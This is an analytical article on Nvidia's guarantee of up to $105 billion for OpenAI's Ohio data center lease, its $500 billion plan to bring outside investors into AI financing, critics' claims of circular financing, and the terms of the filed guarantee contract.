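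Without the guarantee, OpenAI might have bought the same Nvidia chips later or put them somewhere else. James Thorne, chief market strategist at Wellington Altus, argues that the world remains short of computing, memory and power. If he is right and the shortage lasts until 2028, other buyers would take most of the chips meant for Ohio. The guarantee would then mainly change where the chips go and when Nvidia sells them.

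Bringing an order forward can still mislead investors. If OpenAI buys $60 billion of chips in 2028 instead of 2030, Nvidia's growth looks faster in 2028, but the company then needs $60 billion of other orders in 2030 to replace that sale. An investor who assumes the 2028 growth rate will continue will overestimate Nvidia's later sales.

### How much demand depends on Nvidia's support

The Ohio guarantee has not yet added to Nvidia's revenue, because the campus will not open before 2028. The critics' case is stronger for future orders. Huang puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, part of a $600 billion opportunity through 2030. The signed guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, about 35 percent of that capacity.

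Nvidia's equity stakes can affect revenue sooner. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in six months, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Its revenue for the six months was $177.8 billion. If all of the $42.4 billion had gone to customers who immediately spent it on Nvidia chips, those orders would have made up 24 percent of revenue.

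The actual share of the money that returned directly to Nvidia is surely lower, because some of it went to companies that buy few chips and because customers spend investments over several years. But the calculation leaves out chips that customers bought with loans they could get only with Nvidia's backing.

The critics rely on a handful of other deals to show a pattern:

- **CoreWeave**, a company that rents out AI computing. Nvidia owns about 7 percent of it and agreed in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity it cannot sell. Nvidia had earlier agreed to spend $1.3 billion on CoreWeave's services. The total of $7.6 billion is almost the same as the $7.5 billion that Fortune estimated CoreWeave had spent on Nvidia chips, but Nvidia owes the larger part only if other customers stay away.
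- **Anthropic.** Nvidia committed up to $10 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips, as a November article by Fortune (2025) described.
- **xAI**, the AI company that has since merged into SpaceX. The investment firm Valor Equity Partners raised $5.4 billion through a separate entity to buy Nvidia chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michael Burry Just Called Nvidia’s SpaceX Chip Deal ‘Fugazi.’* (2026). Nvidia was one of the investors.
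- **Smaller cloud companies in Texas.** In July, press reports said Nvidia had signed data center leases worth up to $50 billion to support them.

These deals do not show that most of Nvidia's customers need its help. Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of its data center business comes from customers other than the largest cloud companies (Estrada, 2026). That half probably includes most of the customers that need Nvidia's credit, along with many that do not. The other half also depends partly on Nvidia's support, because the large cloud companies buy some of their chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic.

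Nvidia's support therefore probably accounts for a minority of its current sales. Its published accounts do not allow a precise figure.

### Are investors paying too much?

Nvidia kept about 55 percent of its revenue as operating profit after tax in the July quarter. At that rate, one generation of chips for the Ohio site, worth about $175 billion, would bring in roughly $96 billion in profit, or 2 percent of Nvidia's late-July market value of $4.72 trillion. If the chips would not sell at all without the guarantee, an investor who had wrongly counted on that one sale would have overpaid by only about 2 percent.

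The error is much larger if investors expect the sale to repeat. If OpenAI replaced the chips every three years, Nvidia would make a profit of about $32 billion a year from the site. In July, investors valued Nvidia at about 22 times its annual profit, measured the same way. At that multiple, the Ohio business would be worth about $700 billion, or 15 percent of the company's value. The critics' claim about Nvidia's share price therefore depends mostly on how long OpenAI keeps buying and how many other customers resemble it.

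Burry also points to Nvidia's dependence on a few buyers. If Microsoft, which he believes is its largest customer, cut its spending on Nvidia chips by 20 percent, Nvidia's revenue would fall by 4.2 percent, according to Oninvest. The guarantee adds to this risk, because losing OpenAI as a customer could also leave Nvidia paying for the buildings.

Investors sometimes treat uncertain orders as firm ones. AMD's shares fell on 1 July after a report that Meta, one of its largest customers, planned to sell spare computing capacity. Meta had agreed to take up to six gigawatts of AMD chips, but theboringfinanceguy notes that only the first gigawatt was close to firm.

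Nvidia's investors clearly took notice of the issue in July, selling its shares when the report appeared. State of AI suggests that they have become too tolerant since then. Nvidia's first lease guarantee, disclosed in late 2025, was capped at $860 million. In August 2026, its shares traded near a record high on the day it signed guarantees capped at $105 billion. State of AI argues that this looked like good news only because investors had been expecting $250 billion. That may be part of the explanation, but strong technology earnings had also lifted the shares.

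### Inflated revenue and hidden risk

Critics often accuse Nvidia of inflating its revenue and of hiding its risk as if these were one charge. They need different evidence.

The evidence for fake revenue is weak. Nvidia ships real chips that customers pay for and use. Theboringfinanceguy, a critic of these deals, rejects the word "fraud" and argues that the companies' figures are real but not independent of one another. Hammerstone Markets, a market commentator, called circular deals a "cousin" of the Ponzi scheme because they need constant new money. The comparison fits OpenAI's need for funding better than it fits Nvidia's sales, since a Ponzi scheme has no product.

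A milder version of the charge is more convincing. If Nvidia gives OpenAI a valuable guarantee for free, OpenAI is in effect getting a discount on its chips. AMD, which promised OpenAI shares, will have to subtract their value from the revenue it reports. If Nvidia's expected loss each year is 2 percent of the guaranteed amount, and that amount falls evenly from $105 billion to zero over 20 years, the guarantee would cost Nvidia about $21 billion, or 12 percent of the price of the first generation of chips. The 2 percent is only an assumption, but at any rate close to it, most of the revenue would be genuine.

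The critics may have a stronger case against Nvidia's profits than against its revenue. In the six months to July, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings, about 17 percent of its profit before tax. Some of those holdings are in its own customers, so when Nvidia's money and chips help a customer grow, the customer's shares can rise in value and Nvidia can report that rise as profit. Nvidia reports these gains separately from its operating profit, so investors can exclude them.

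The signed guarantee transfers risk from SB Energy's lenders to Nvidia's shareholders, which revenue figures cannot show. But on the day it signed, Nvidia disclosed the guarantee's cap and the events that would require it to pay. On about 11 August, Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore had told clients that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly limited to guarantees for a couple of smaller cloud companies. That was out of date within a week, but only because Nvidia had signed and disclosed the new guarantee. The August announcement did omit the minimum values Nvidia was guaranteeing for the buildings, which made the risk hard to price.

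Burry's complaint about hidden risk fits the xAI deal better. According to the Miami Herald, he described it as a way to make tens of billions of dollars of chips "disappear from balance sheets in 8-12 byzantine steps". The newspaper names the insurer Athene, which holds $103 billion of assets with no observable market price, as part of the deal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell who loses money if the chips lose their value.

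He expects the same from the $500 billion of AI financing that Nvidia announced with Wall Street firms on 10 August. In a post that *Michael Burry* (Kass, 2026) reproduced two days later, Burry wrote that Nvidia would take 25 percent stakes and guarantee the future value of the chips. Chips lose value much faster than land and buildings, so such guarantees would probably be riskier per dollar than Nvidia's guarantee of the Ohio lease.

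## The case for the guarantee and the case for a smaller one

Jensen Huang made Nvidia's case in two essays in August 2026. On 10 August, he proposed that outside investors provide most of the money for AI data centers. On 17 August, he explained why Nvidia had just backed OpenAI's Ohio lease with up to $105 billion of its own credit. Someone could reasonably support the plan for outside investment and still oppose the guarantee.

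Huang lost his job as chief executive that November. Stratechery's *The End of Jensen* (2026) blames his conflicts with the US government. His essays are still the fullest account of why Nvidia signed.

### Buildings as a scarce part

Nvidia has long used its size to reserve scarce supplies, such as memory and the advanced packaging that joins chips. In the essay Nvidia published on 17 August, Huang argues that land, power and building shells have become just as scarce, so Nvidia should reserve them too.

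On that view, $105 billion is large but in proportion to Nvidia's other commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that Nvidia's supply commitments alone grew by nearly $250 billion in a single quarter.

The comparison with memory is weaker than Huang makes it sound. Nvidia owns the memory it buys and can put it into a chip for any customer, but SB Energy will own the Ohio buildings and OpenAI will occupy them. OpenAI's bankruptcy could also leave Nvidia with a bill under the guarantee, whereas what Nvidia owes on a memory order doesn't depend on any one customer staying solvent. Still, both commitments become expensive if demand for AI falls, so Nvidia could take losses on its parts and its guarantee at the same time.

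Huang limits the argument to a few customers. Large cloud companies and businesses with investment-grade ratings find and finance their own sites, and he expects them to continue to make up most of Nvidia's business. AI labs are the exception because their credit has not kept up with their growth. He promises that Nvidia will be "strategic and disciplined" about how many more sites it backs, but sets no limit in dollars or gigawatts.

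He has a point about scarcity, given that three other large companies had shown interest in the Ohio campus.

### What Nvidia gets for its credit

Nvidia's first benefit from the guarantee is a site closed to its competitors. According to Futurum, OpenAI also plans to use 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD and roughly 10 gigawatts of custom chips designed with Broadcom. Huang counts 12 gigawatts for Nvidia, which would be less than half of OpenAI's planned capacity. Futurum calls the guarantee a purchase of exclusivity, which seems a fair description.

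Accounts differ on how far Nvidia's exclusivity extends. Futurum says it covers all 8 IT gigawatts for the life of the lease, while Hong describes Nvidia as the exclusive supplier for the initial phase. If Futurum is right, Nvidia secured exclusivity over the whole campus by guaranteeing about half of it.

The second thing is sales, which Huang estimates at $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of chips in Ohio, assuming about 1.5 million Nvidia processors in the first 4.25 IT gigawatts.

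His figure of $600 billion through 2030 covers all of OpenAI's sites. That is about $136 billion a year, or around a third of what Nvidia would sell in a year at its July-quarter rate.

The $600 billion is best read as an optimistic case, because it is hard to reach with the 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments. Huang's Ohio figures imply $35 billion to $47 billion of chips per gigawatt, so the chips for 12 gigawatts would be worth $424 billion to $565 billion. The $600 billion fits much better with 16 gigawatts, the figure Huang gives if Nvidia also backs the second part of the Ohio campus. Nvidia has not agreed to do that, and OpenAI doesn't expect to finish the campus until 2032.

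Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion under the guarantee. One generation of chips would bring in 1.4 to 1.9 times that amount in revenue, but the profit, roughly $96 billion, would be slightly less than it. Futurum, which thought the sales were worth the risk, used a lower exposure, although Nvidia had disclosed the $105 billion cap three days earlier. It estimated that Nvidia was backing $42 billion to $85 billion of assets and concluded that one generation would bring in two to five times the exposure.

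That could still be a good bet for Nvidia. How good depends on how many of the chips it would have sold anyway. Suppose there are only two outcomes. Either OpenAI buys one generation of chips and pays its rent, or it fails before buying any and Nvidia pays the full $105 billion. Nvidia breaks even at the following odds:

| Share of the chip sales that needed the guarantee | Extra profit if all goes well | Chance of the bad outcome at which Nvidia breaks even |
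|---|---|---|
| All | $96 billion | 48% |
| Half | $48 billion | 31% |
| A tenth | $9.6 billion | 8% |

The possible outcomes are more varied than the table shows. OpenAI might fail after buying one or two generations, and a new tenant might cover much of the bill. The table also assumes that if OpenAI fails, Nvidia still makes the sales that did not depend on the guarantee.

Even so, the table shows a problem for Nvidia's defenders, because the guarantee makes most sense for shareholders if OpenAI would not have bought the chips without it, which is what the critics allege. If OpenAI would have bought nearly all of them anyway, the critics are mostly wrong that Nvidia is propping up demand, but Nvidia has taken on $105 billion of risk for very little in return.

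### "OpenAI will pay the lease"

Huang bases his denial that the deal is circular on this one sentence about cash, but the critics are asking whose credit makes the lease possible. Huang largely agrees with them on that point, writing in the same essay that AI labs lack the "investment-grade financing capacity" to secure sites on their own.

Calling the deal circular doesn't make it a bad one. A better defense would be that OpenAI or SB Energy pays Nvidia a fair price for the risk, as they would pay a bank or an insurer, but Huang's essay mentions no fee.

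He had answered differently a week earlier. In his 10 August essay, also published by Nvidia, he raised the same question himself and wrote that the plan he was announcing "is designed to address that concern", because independent investors would decide which projects deserved money. He thereby accepted that it matters who judges the risk and who bears it. The Ohio guarantee does worse by that standard than the plan does.

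### The plan for outside money

Many critics of the Ohio guarantee accept customer financing in principle but want outsiders to carry most of the risk. Nvidia tried to arrange this with its 10 August plan.

Nvidia (2026) announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR and the bank Goldman Sachs. Together they would set up platforms to raise more than $500 billion over time that Nvidia's customers could use to pay for computing. Huang said he had approached only these six firms and none turned him down, according to Gillespie (2026). That shows real interest, though signing a memorandum requires very little of a firm.

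Roytburg (2026) explains in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* how such a deal could work. A separate company raises money to buy Nvidia chips and data center equipment, and leases the computing power to an AI company for regular payments. The separate company borrows against those payments, and a firm such as Apollo or KKR places the debt with insurers and retirement funds.

The $500 billion is a target, and State of AI's *Nvidia Wants Wall Street to Underwrite GPUs Like Toll Roads* (2026) notes that it came without a schedule, terms or a commitment from any individual firm. Huang wrote that the money was neither Nvidia revenue nor a single fund.

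There is certainly demand for such financing. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) puts the expected spending of the five biggest data center builders at roughly $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, with a growing part of it borrowed. Outside investors were already lending against AI chips before Nvidia's plan. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* (2026), Apollo and Blackstone had built a $35 billion financing vehicle around Google's chips, and Morgan Stanley had arranged a $917 million loan against Nvidia chips owned by the cloud company Lambda.

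Hong reports that in July the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that certain data center debt falls outside a rule requiring firms that package loans for sale to keep part of the risk. That conclusion helps Nvidia raise outside money, but it weakens the claim that outsiders will judge each project carefully, because a firm that earns a fee for arranging a loan and then sells all of it has less reason to worry about repayment.

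### What a 25 percent share of the risk means

Huang said Nvidia might support up to 25 percent of some projects by guaranteeing part of the equipment's future value. He called this substantially lower than other arrangements for financing computing but did not name any.

Whether Nvidia would bear a quarter of the risk and investors three quarters depends on who loses money first, which neither Huang's essay nor the announcement specifies.

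In a hypothetical project with $10 billion of chips, the investors count on selling the chips for $4 billion when the lease ends, and Nvidia agrees to cover up to $2.5 billion of any shortfall. If Nvidia takes the first losses, it pays the whole shortfall up to that limit. If it shares losses in proportion, it pays a quarter of any shortfall.

| Chips sell for | Shortfall | Investors' loss if Nvidia pays first | Investors' loss if Nvidia pays a quarter |
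|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0.75 billion |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1 billion | $2.6 billion |

In the first version, investors lose nothing on resale until the chips fetch less than $1.5 billion, so they would have little reason to question Nvidia's forecast of what its chips will be worth. State of AI expects something close to this version and compares it to a manufacturer's finance arm that absorbs the first losses, a structure that has had mixed results in aircraft, cars and telecom equipment.

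In either version, investors still bear the risk that the AI company stops paying partway through the lease. In the Ohio deal, by contrast, Nvidia has promised to cover some of the rent.

If Nvidia gave the maximum 25 percent support to projects worth $500 billion, it would be exposed to as much as $125 billion, more than the cap on the signed guarantee. Huang said only that Nvidia "may" support "some cases", so the actual figure would probably be far lower.

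By a rough comparison, the Ohio guarantee is well above 25 percent. Nvidia has said that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total, according to Hong, so the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $213 billion to $255 billion. The $105 billion cap is 41 to 49 percent of that, though the comparison is imperfect because the cap also covers some rent and power payments.

### Analysts who liked the plan

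Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley said the plan eased worries about circular financing because outsiders would provide most of the capital and Nvidia's role would be limited. Vivek Arya of Bank of America mostly agreed, according to Roytburg. Arya added that Nvidia's chips are unusually easy to finance because one operator can pass them to another, and because updates to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, can keep them useful for longer.

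Moore's argument is sound for the 10 August plan, because when an insurer risks its own money by lending to a data center, Nvidia is no longer the only one vouching for the customer. But the argument does little to support the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed a week later. Morgan Stanley also advised Nvidia on the Ohio deal, although banks are supposed to keep their analysts separate from their advisers.

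Huang offers some evidence for Arya's argument about resale value. The hourly price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use.

These figures count against the idea that AI chips become worthless after two or three years. But State of AI points out that Huang doesn't name his sources for the prices, and that the prices come from a period when computing was consistently scarce. Nobody has yet seen what a five-year-old AI chip sells for when demand is falling, which is when a lender would most likely have to sell one.

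*KEEP THE “INFRA” IN AI INFRA* (2026), a note on the plan by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, similarly argues that what matters to a lender is whether a customer will still pay for the capacity when the first contract ends. The firm rejects the comparison between a rack of chips and a toll road, because chips go out of date quickly and a few customers account for much of the demand. It thinks careful contracts could solve some of these problems, for instance by setting money aside for new chips and letting lenders replace a failed operator.

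Investors weren't immediately persuaded. State of AI reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 2 percent on 10 August and that the investor Mark Cuban warned subsidizing customers' purchases makes the market fragile. The Next Web wrote that outside underwriters could answer the charge of circularity, but only "if the underwriting is real".

### A price cut by other means

Ben Thompson takes a less friendly view in *Nvidia's Risky Business*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He calls the 25 percent support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Nvidia puts its own profits at risk so that customers can borrow more cheaply, which makes its chips cheaper to own at the same list price.

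Suppose a customer borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays $2.5 billion of it at the end of each year for four years. If Nvidia's support lowers the interest rate by 2 percentage points, the customer saves $500 million over the life of the loan. That is equivalent to a 5 percent discount on the chips, ignoring the fact that the savings are spread over four years.

Nvidia has good reasons to prefer financing support to an ordinary discount. A lower list price would also benefit Microsoft and other customers that can already borrow cheaply, while financing support goes only to those that need it. Nvidia's reported profit margin also stays high, at least until the company has to recognize the cost of the support.

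Thompson thinks competition explains the timing. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips and can fund data centers on a scale few others can match. Google said in June that it would raise $85 billion by selling shares. If a shortage of capital is limiting new data centers, customers may care more about upfront cost than about chip performance. He also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are becoming less dependent on CUDA, which puts further pressure on Nvidia's prices.

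This reading fits the Ohio deal well, although Thompson was writing about the 10 August plan. A company with no serious competitors would have little need to guarantee a customer's rent in return for exclusivity. Thompson's suggestion that Nvidia's profits are already under pressure is less clearly right, because Nvidia still kept more than half its revenue as profit in the July quarter.

### Retirement savings

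Thompson worries more about whose money the six firms would use. When Google sells shares to pay for data centers, the buyers know they own something risky, and they can see the price every day. Insurers and pension funds look for safe assets because they have promised people fixed payments. Much of what they buy from private lenders has no daily market price, so losses can stay hidden for a long time.

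The firms in the plan are closely tied to these savings. Apollo, for example, owns Athene, the insurer that Michael Burry had already brought into the dispute when he criticized the xAI deal.

There is a sensible case for using this money. Roytburg explains that an insurer may owe annuity payments for decades, so it wants assets that pay out for as long. A data center with a reliable tenant could fit, but the buildings suit this purpose much better than the chips. Huang himself says a successful chip earns money for about a decade, and many annuities last longer.

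The division of risk therefore looks backwards if the aim is to protect retirement savings. In Ohio, Nvidia is backing the land, power and buildings, the parts that suit a pension fund best. Under the 10 August plan, outside investors would pay for computing, which loses value faster, and Nvidia would cover at most a quarter.

Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) lists events that could hurt everyone in such deals at once: an AI lab might find a far more efficient way to build models, politicians might restrict data centers, or a glut of chips might replace the shortage. Spreading the debt over many pension funds reduces each fund's loss, but not the likelihood of these events.

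Thompson's example of how badly this can end is Jay Cooke, an American banker who agreed in 1870 to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Other financiers weren't interested, so Cooke advertised the bonds heavily to the public. When he ran out of buyers in 1873, his bank failed and set off a financial panic. The railway eventually finished its line.

The comparison is useful but inexact, because the institutions Huang approached said yes, and they employ professional loan assessors. Thompson also allows that Nvidia's support may never cost it anything if AI revenue grows fast enough for companies to pay for data centers out of their own earnings. Later that week, he said the plan might help the industry reach that point, but it also "expands the blast radius of a bubble".

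### From $250 billion to $105 billion

While Nvidia was presenting the plan for outside money, it was renegotiating the Ohio guarantee. On 14 August, the Journal reported that Nvidia expected to guarantee less than $120 billion at first because investors had raised concerns about its risk. Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the story the same day. Nvidia would cover only the first phase, roughly 5 of the 10 gigawatts, and decide about the rest later. Three days later, it signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion.

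Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. The table compares each version with the share of the campus it covered, assuming that the July figure was for all of it:

| Version | Amount | Share of the campus | Amount per 1% of the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed guarantee, 26 July | About $250 billion | 100% | $2.5 billion |
| Revised talks, 14 August | Under $120 billion | About 50% | Under $2.4 billion |
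| Signed guarantee, 17 August | Up to $105 billion | 53% | Up to $2.0 billion |

At the July rate, smaller coverage accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion cut. The other $28 billion or so comes from a smaller guarantee for each building, and much of that reduction may have come in the last few days of talks.

Much of the cut could also be temporary. If Nvidia used its option on the remaining 3.75 IT gigawatts at the same rate, it would add about $93 billion and bring the total to around $198 billion. That is a fifth less than the July figure, a much smaller cut than the headlines suggested. But Nvidia doesn't have to use the option, and it can first wait to see whether OpenAI pays its rent on the first buildings.

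The Journal's sources said investors forced Nvidia to reduce the guarantee. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* treats this as obvious, since nothing about the campus had changed in three weeks. In *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and had made investors very nervous.

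Investor pressure is the best available explanation, but probably not the only one. Nvidia also had little reason to commit in 2026 to buildings that may not open until the early 2030s. At the time, no one was even seeking permits for most of the power plants those buildings need. Patrizio raises the possibility that Nvidia had doubts about OpenAI, but that is hard to reconcile with its decision to guarantee $105 billion.

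Howard also said that Nvidia's turn to Wall Street made its risk more acceptable. The two events came close together, but none of the six firms has publicly agreed to take over the part of the Ohio campus that Nvidia left out of its guarantee. On 20 August, Futurum was still asking whether any of the firms' money would go into the campus.

The shares' response to the smaller guarantee is difficult to measure because the Journal's report came out on a Friday evening, and by the time investors could trade on it on Monday, the signing was also news. The shares were near a record high that day, so investors clearly accepted $105 billion, but no one can know whether they would have accepted $250 billion by then.

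### The plan by December 2026

The plan for outside money seems to have made little visible progress. Hoffman and Pfab (2026), in *A $500bn AI financing question remains after stellar Nvidia earnings*, treated it as unresolved two days after Nvidia reported its August results. As of early December, none of the six partnerships appears to have announced a completed financing. Deals of this size can take many months to arrange, so the plan hasn't necessarily failed, but nobody can yet check how much of the risk outsiders will accept, or on what terms.

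Huang's departure adds to the uncertainty. The 25 percent limit and the promise to be disciplined about new sites were policies he stated in his essays, and his successors can change them.

Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive, has so far sounded cautious. In November, she said the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). That should reassure shareholders who feared Nvidia might have to pay for a campus that was never built. It helps SB Energy less, because the company needs the guarantee to raise that financing.

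## What the signed guarantee obliges Nvidia to pay

If OpenAI stops paying for a finished building at the Ohio campus, Nvidia owes SB Energy the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy can recover from a new tenant or a buyer. The contract also sets out when Nvidia must pay, how much it can owe and when the guarantee ends.

Nvidia summarized the terms in an 8-K, the form on which US companies report major events to the securities regulator. It later attached a template of the contract, titled "Form of Residual Value Guaranty", to its August accounts. The template leaves the date and the landlord's name blank, presumably because Nvidia signed several guarantees with different SB Energy companies. The signed versions may differ in detail.

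In the template's opening lines, the landlord agrees to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provides the guarantee. This supports the critics' view that OpenAI could not have obtained this lease on its own credit. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have obtained any lease, since lawyers often include such a line to help make a guarantee enforceable.

### From a missed payment to a bill

A late rent payment does not by itself oblige Nvidia to pay anything. Under the template that Nvidia filed, events run in this order:

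1. OpenAI misses a payment or becomes insolvent. SB Energy has to tell Nvidia, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease alive but doesn't have to.
2. If the problem is a missed payment, the time that OpenAI and Nvidia have to fix it runs out.
3. SB Energy has the right to end the lease and actually intends to do so. Only now has a trigger event occurred, and SB Energy sends Nvidia a formal notice.
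4. Nvidia gets a set period to check that the trigger is genuine. It pays certain costs in the meantime.
5. Before the period ends, Nvidia chooses what should happen to the building.
6. If SB Energy recovers less than the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the shortfall.

SB Energy therefore can't keep the lease in force and forward OpenAI's unpaid bills to Nvidia. Before asking Nvidia to cover running costs, it must also use up OpenAI's security deposit and a reserve meant for debt payments. As long as Nvidia keeps up with certain payments, SB Energy can enforce the guarantee only if it is also pursuing OpenAI's parent company, which has guaranteed the tenant's obligations, and claiming on the tenant's insurance for lost rent. Any money it collects from the parent or the insurer reduces Nvidia's maximum liability dollar for dollar, or goes to Nvidia if Nvidia has already paid.

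Nvidia owes no shortfall on a building until SB Energy has finished it to the standard in the lease. The template appears to allow SB Energy to finish a building after OpenAI has gone and then claim on the guarantee. If so, OpenAI could fail in 2029 and Nvidia could owe money on a building that opens in 2030. If SB Energy decides a building isn't worth finishing, it and Nvidia can agree to abandon it, and the guarantee ends.

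### Nvidia's choices after a default

On the day Nvidia signed, Dina said SB Energy would first try to find a new tenant at the same price, then try to sell, and only then turn to Nvidia. The template, which came out nine days later, gives Nvidia more control than Dina described.

| Nvidia's choice | What happens to the building | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | The tenant's costs, but no shortfall |
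| Re-let | SB Energy makes commercially reasonable efforts to find a new tenant | Any shortfall |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the building up for sale | Any shortfall |
| Let the lease end | SB Energy terminates OpenAI's lease | Presumably any shortfall |
| Wait for up to a year | Nothing yet | Certain costs, until it makes one of the other choices |

SB Energy can apparently also choose to re-let. Nvidia blacked out the detailed terms of the first four choices, so Dina's sequence may still apply within them. For example, SB Energy might have to try a sale if it fails to find a tenant.

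Taking over the lease would be useful if Nvidia thought a slump was temporary. As the tenant, it could sublet the building or use it for its own research, and avoid paying what it owed when prices were lowest. Nvidia already does something similar on a smaller scale. Its August accounts list $20 billion of data center leases, with terms of about 15 years, that it has signed and expects to pass on to other companies.

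If Nvidia took over the lease, it would owe the rent as a tenant, and the limit in the guarantee applies only to what it owes as a guarantor. If the slump lasted, taking over the lease could therefore cost Nvidia more than paying the shortfall.

### Rent or buildings

Dina writes that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent, which conflicts with other accounts. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes the same $105 billion as "conditional lease and power payment obligations". Hong and Rooprai and Bautzer mention both the payments and the value of the site, as does Nvidia.

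After a default, Nvidia first pays some of the costs due under the lease while it decides what to do. It may later owe the shortfall as well, so the accounts that mention both payments are right. The shortfall also depends on the lease, because Nvidia's 8-K refers to "the guaranteed minimum value of a lease", as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026).

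That minimum value includes the costs of the data center, power and transmission. An affiliate of SB Energy will sign long-term contracts to buy electricity for OpenAI and commit to upgrades of the regional grid. The affiliate would probably still owe much of the money for both if the data center stood empty.

Rent and building value are hard to separate because a data center is worth roughly what tenants will pay to use it. If OpenAI owed $1 billion a year and the next tenant will pay only $800 million, the building is worth less because it earns $200 million a year less. Making up the lost value therefore means making up the lost rent.

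Dina's version is right that the guarantee is limited. Nvidia hasn't promised to pay OpenAI's rent every month for 20 years, and it owes little or nothing if a new tenant soon agrees to pay as much as OpenAI did.

### The shortfall and the cap

If SB Energy recovers less than the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the shortfall and any outstanding costs, and SB Energy then releases Nvidia from further obligations on that building. The terms Nvidia has published do not give it a share of any surplus.

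On the day of the signing, State of AI asked whether the overall cap of $105 billion applied before or after SB Energy's recoveries. That matters if the guaranteed minimum values total more than $105 billion. If they totaled $150 billion and SB Energy recovered half, Nvidia would owe $75 billion, which is still under the cap. If they totaled $105 billion, recovering half would leave Nvidia owing $52.5 billion.

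The minimum values probably add up to $105 billion. The template's definition of guaranteed minimum value includes the overall cap, and the same schedule lists both the minimum values and the limit for each building. Nvidia did not publish the schedule, so the total is an inference.

The limit for each building also has exceptions. One refers to a subsection that doesn't appear in the published text and is presumably in the redacted formula. Another covers the costs Nvidia pays after a default, some of which count toward the limit while others are owed in addition to it. Nvidia told investors in the 8-K that its "aggregate payment obligation" stops at $105 billion, which suggests that these additional costs count toward the overall cap, but the published contract isn't clear enough to confirm this.

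Nvidia can't transfer its obligations to another company without SB Energy's consent, but SB Energy can sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments.

### Nine phases over 20 years

The guarantees cover nine construction phases that average about 470 megawatts each. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins, between 2028 and 2030.

Nvidia's exposure starts at zero and climbs for about two years, because each phase that opens brings another guarantee into force. Huang wrote in his essay that the exposure declines as OpenAI pays its rent "and capacity comes online". He is right about the rent, but new capacity increases the exposure.

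Nvidia may never be exposed to the full $105 billion at once. If the nine guarantees are equal, one phase opens every three months, and each guarantee shrinks in a straight line over 20 years, the first guarantee will have shrunk by a tenth by the time the ninth phase opens. Nvidia's total exposure would then peak at about $100 billion.

The guarantees may shrink more slowly than they would in a straight line. Nvidia has told investors only that it expects the amounts to decrease over each lease. If a guarantee fell by the same amount each year, a quarter of it would be gone after five years. If it followed the balance of a 20-year mortgage at 6 percent, only 15 percent would be gone by then, and losing a quarter would take about seven and a half years. In that case, Nvidia would carry more of the risk into the mid-2030s.

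EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by that date. No lease has begun in Ohio, so the lack of payments is not evidence that the guarantee there is safe. Nvidia's maximum exposure on all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio still accounted for $105 billion of the total.

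Several events end a guarantee before the 20 years are up:

- OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.
- OpenAI replaces Nvidia's promise with one from a sufficiently strong bank or insurer.
- OpenAI ends the lease in a way the lease allows.
- A replacement tenant, or a company backing it, has a satisfactory rating.

A satisfactory credit rating for OpenAI would release Nvidia permanently. No published term reinstates the guarantee if OpenAI later loses that rating, so SB Energy's lenders would have to rely on OpenAI alone. Nvidia's shareholders are therefore exposed longest if OpenAI's credit stays weak, and the guarantee would still be in force in 2035 only if OpenAI had gone nine years without earning a satisfactory rating.

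Nvidia has an option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts, which it rounds to 3.8 in its accounts. It can use the option in phases, so it could back one or two more buildings without committing to the rest. Each new guarantee would raise the cap.

### What Nvidia withheld

Universal Asset Owners, a newsletter for pension and sovereign wealth funds, expected the full contract to reveal the guaranteed minimum values and the rating OpenAI needs. It called those two terms "the whole risk". Nvidia withheld both when it filed the contract, along with much else:

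| Withheld term | What outsiders can't work out |
|---|---|
| Schedule of guaranteed minimum values | How much Nvidia is backing in each phase and year |
| Shortfall formula and its discount rate | How much a cheaper or later tenant adds to the bill |
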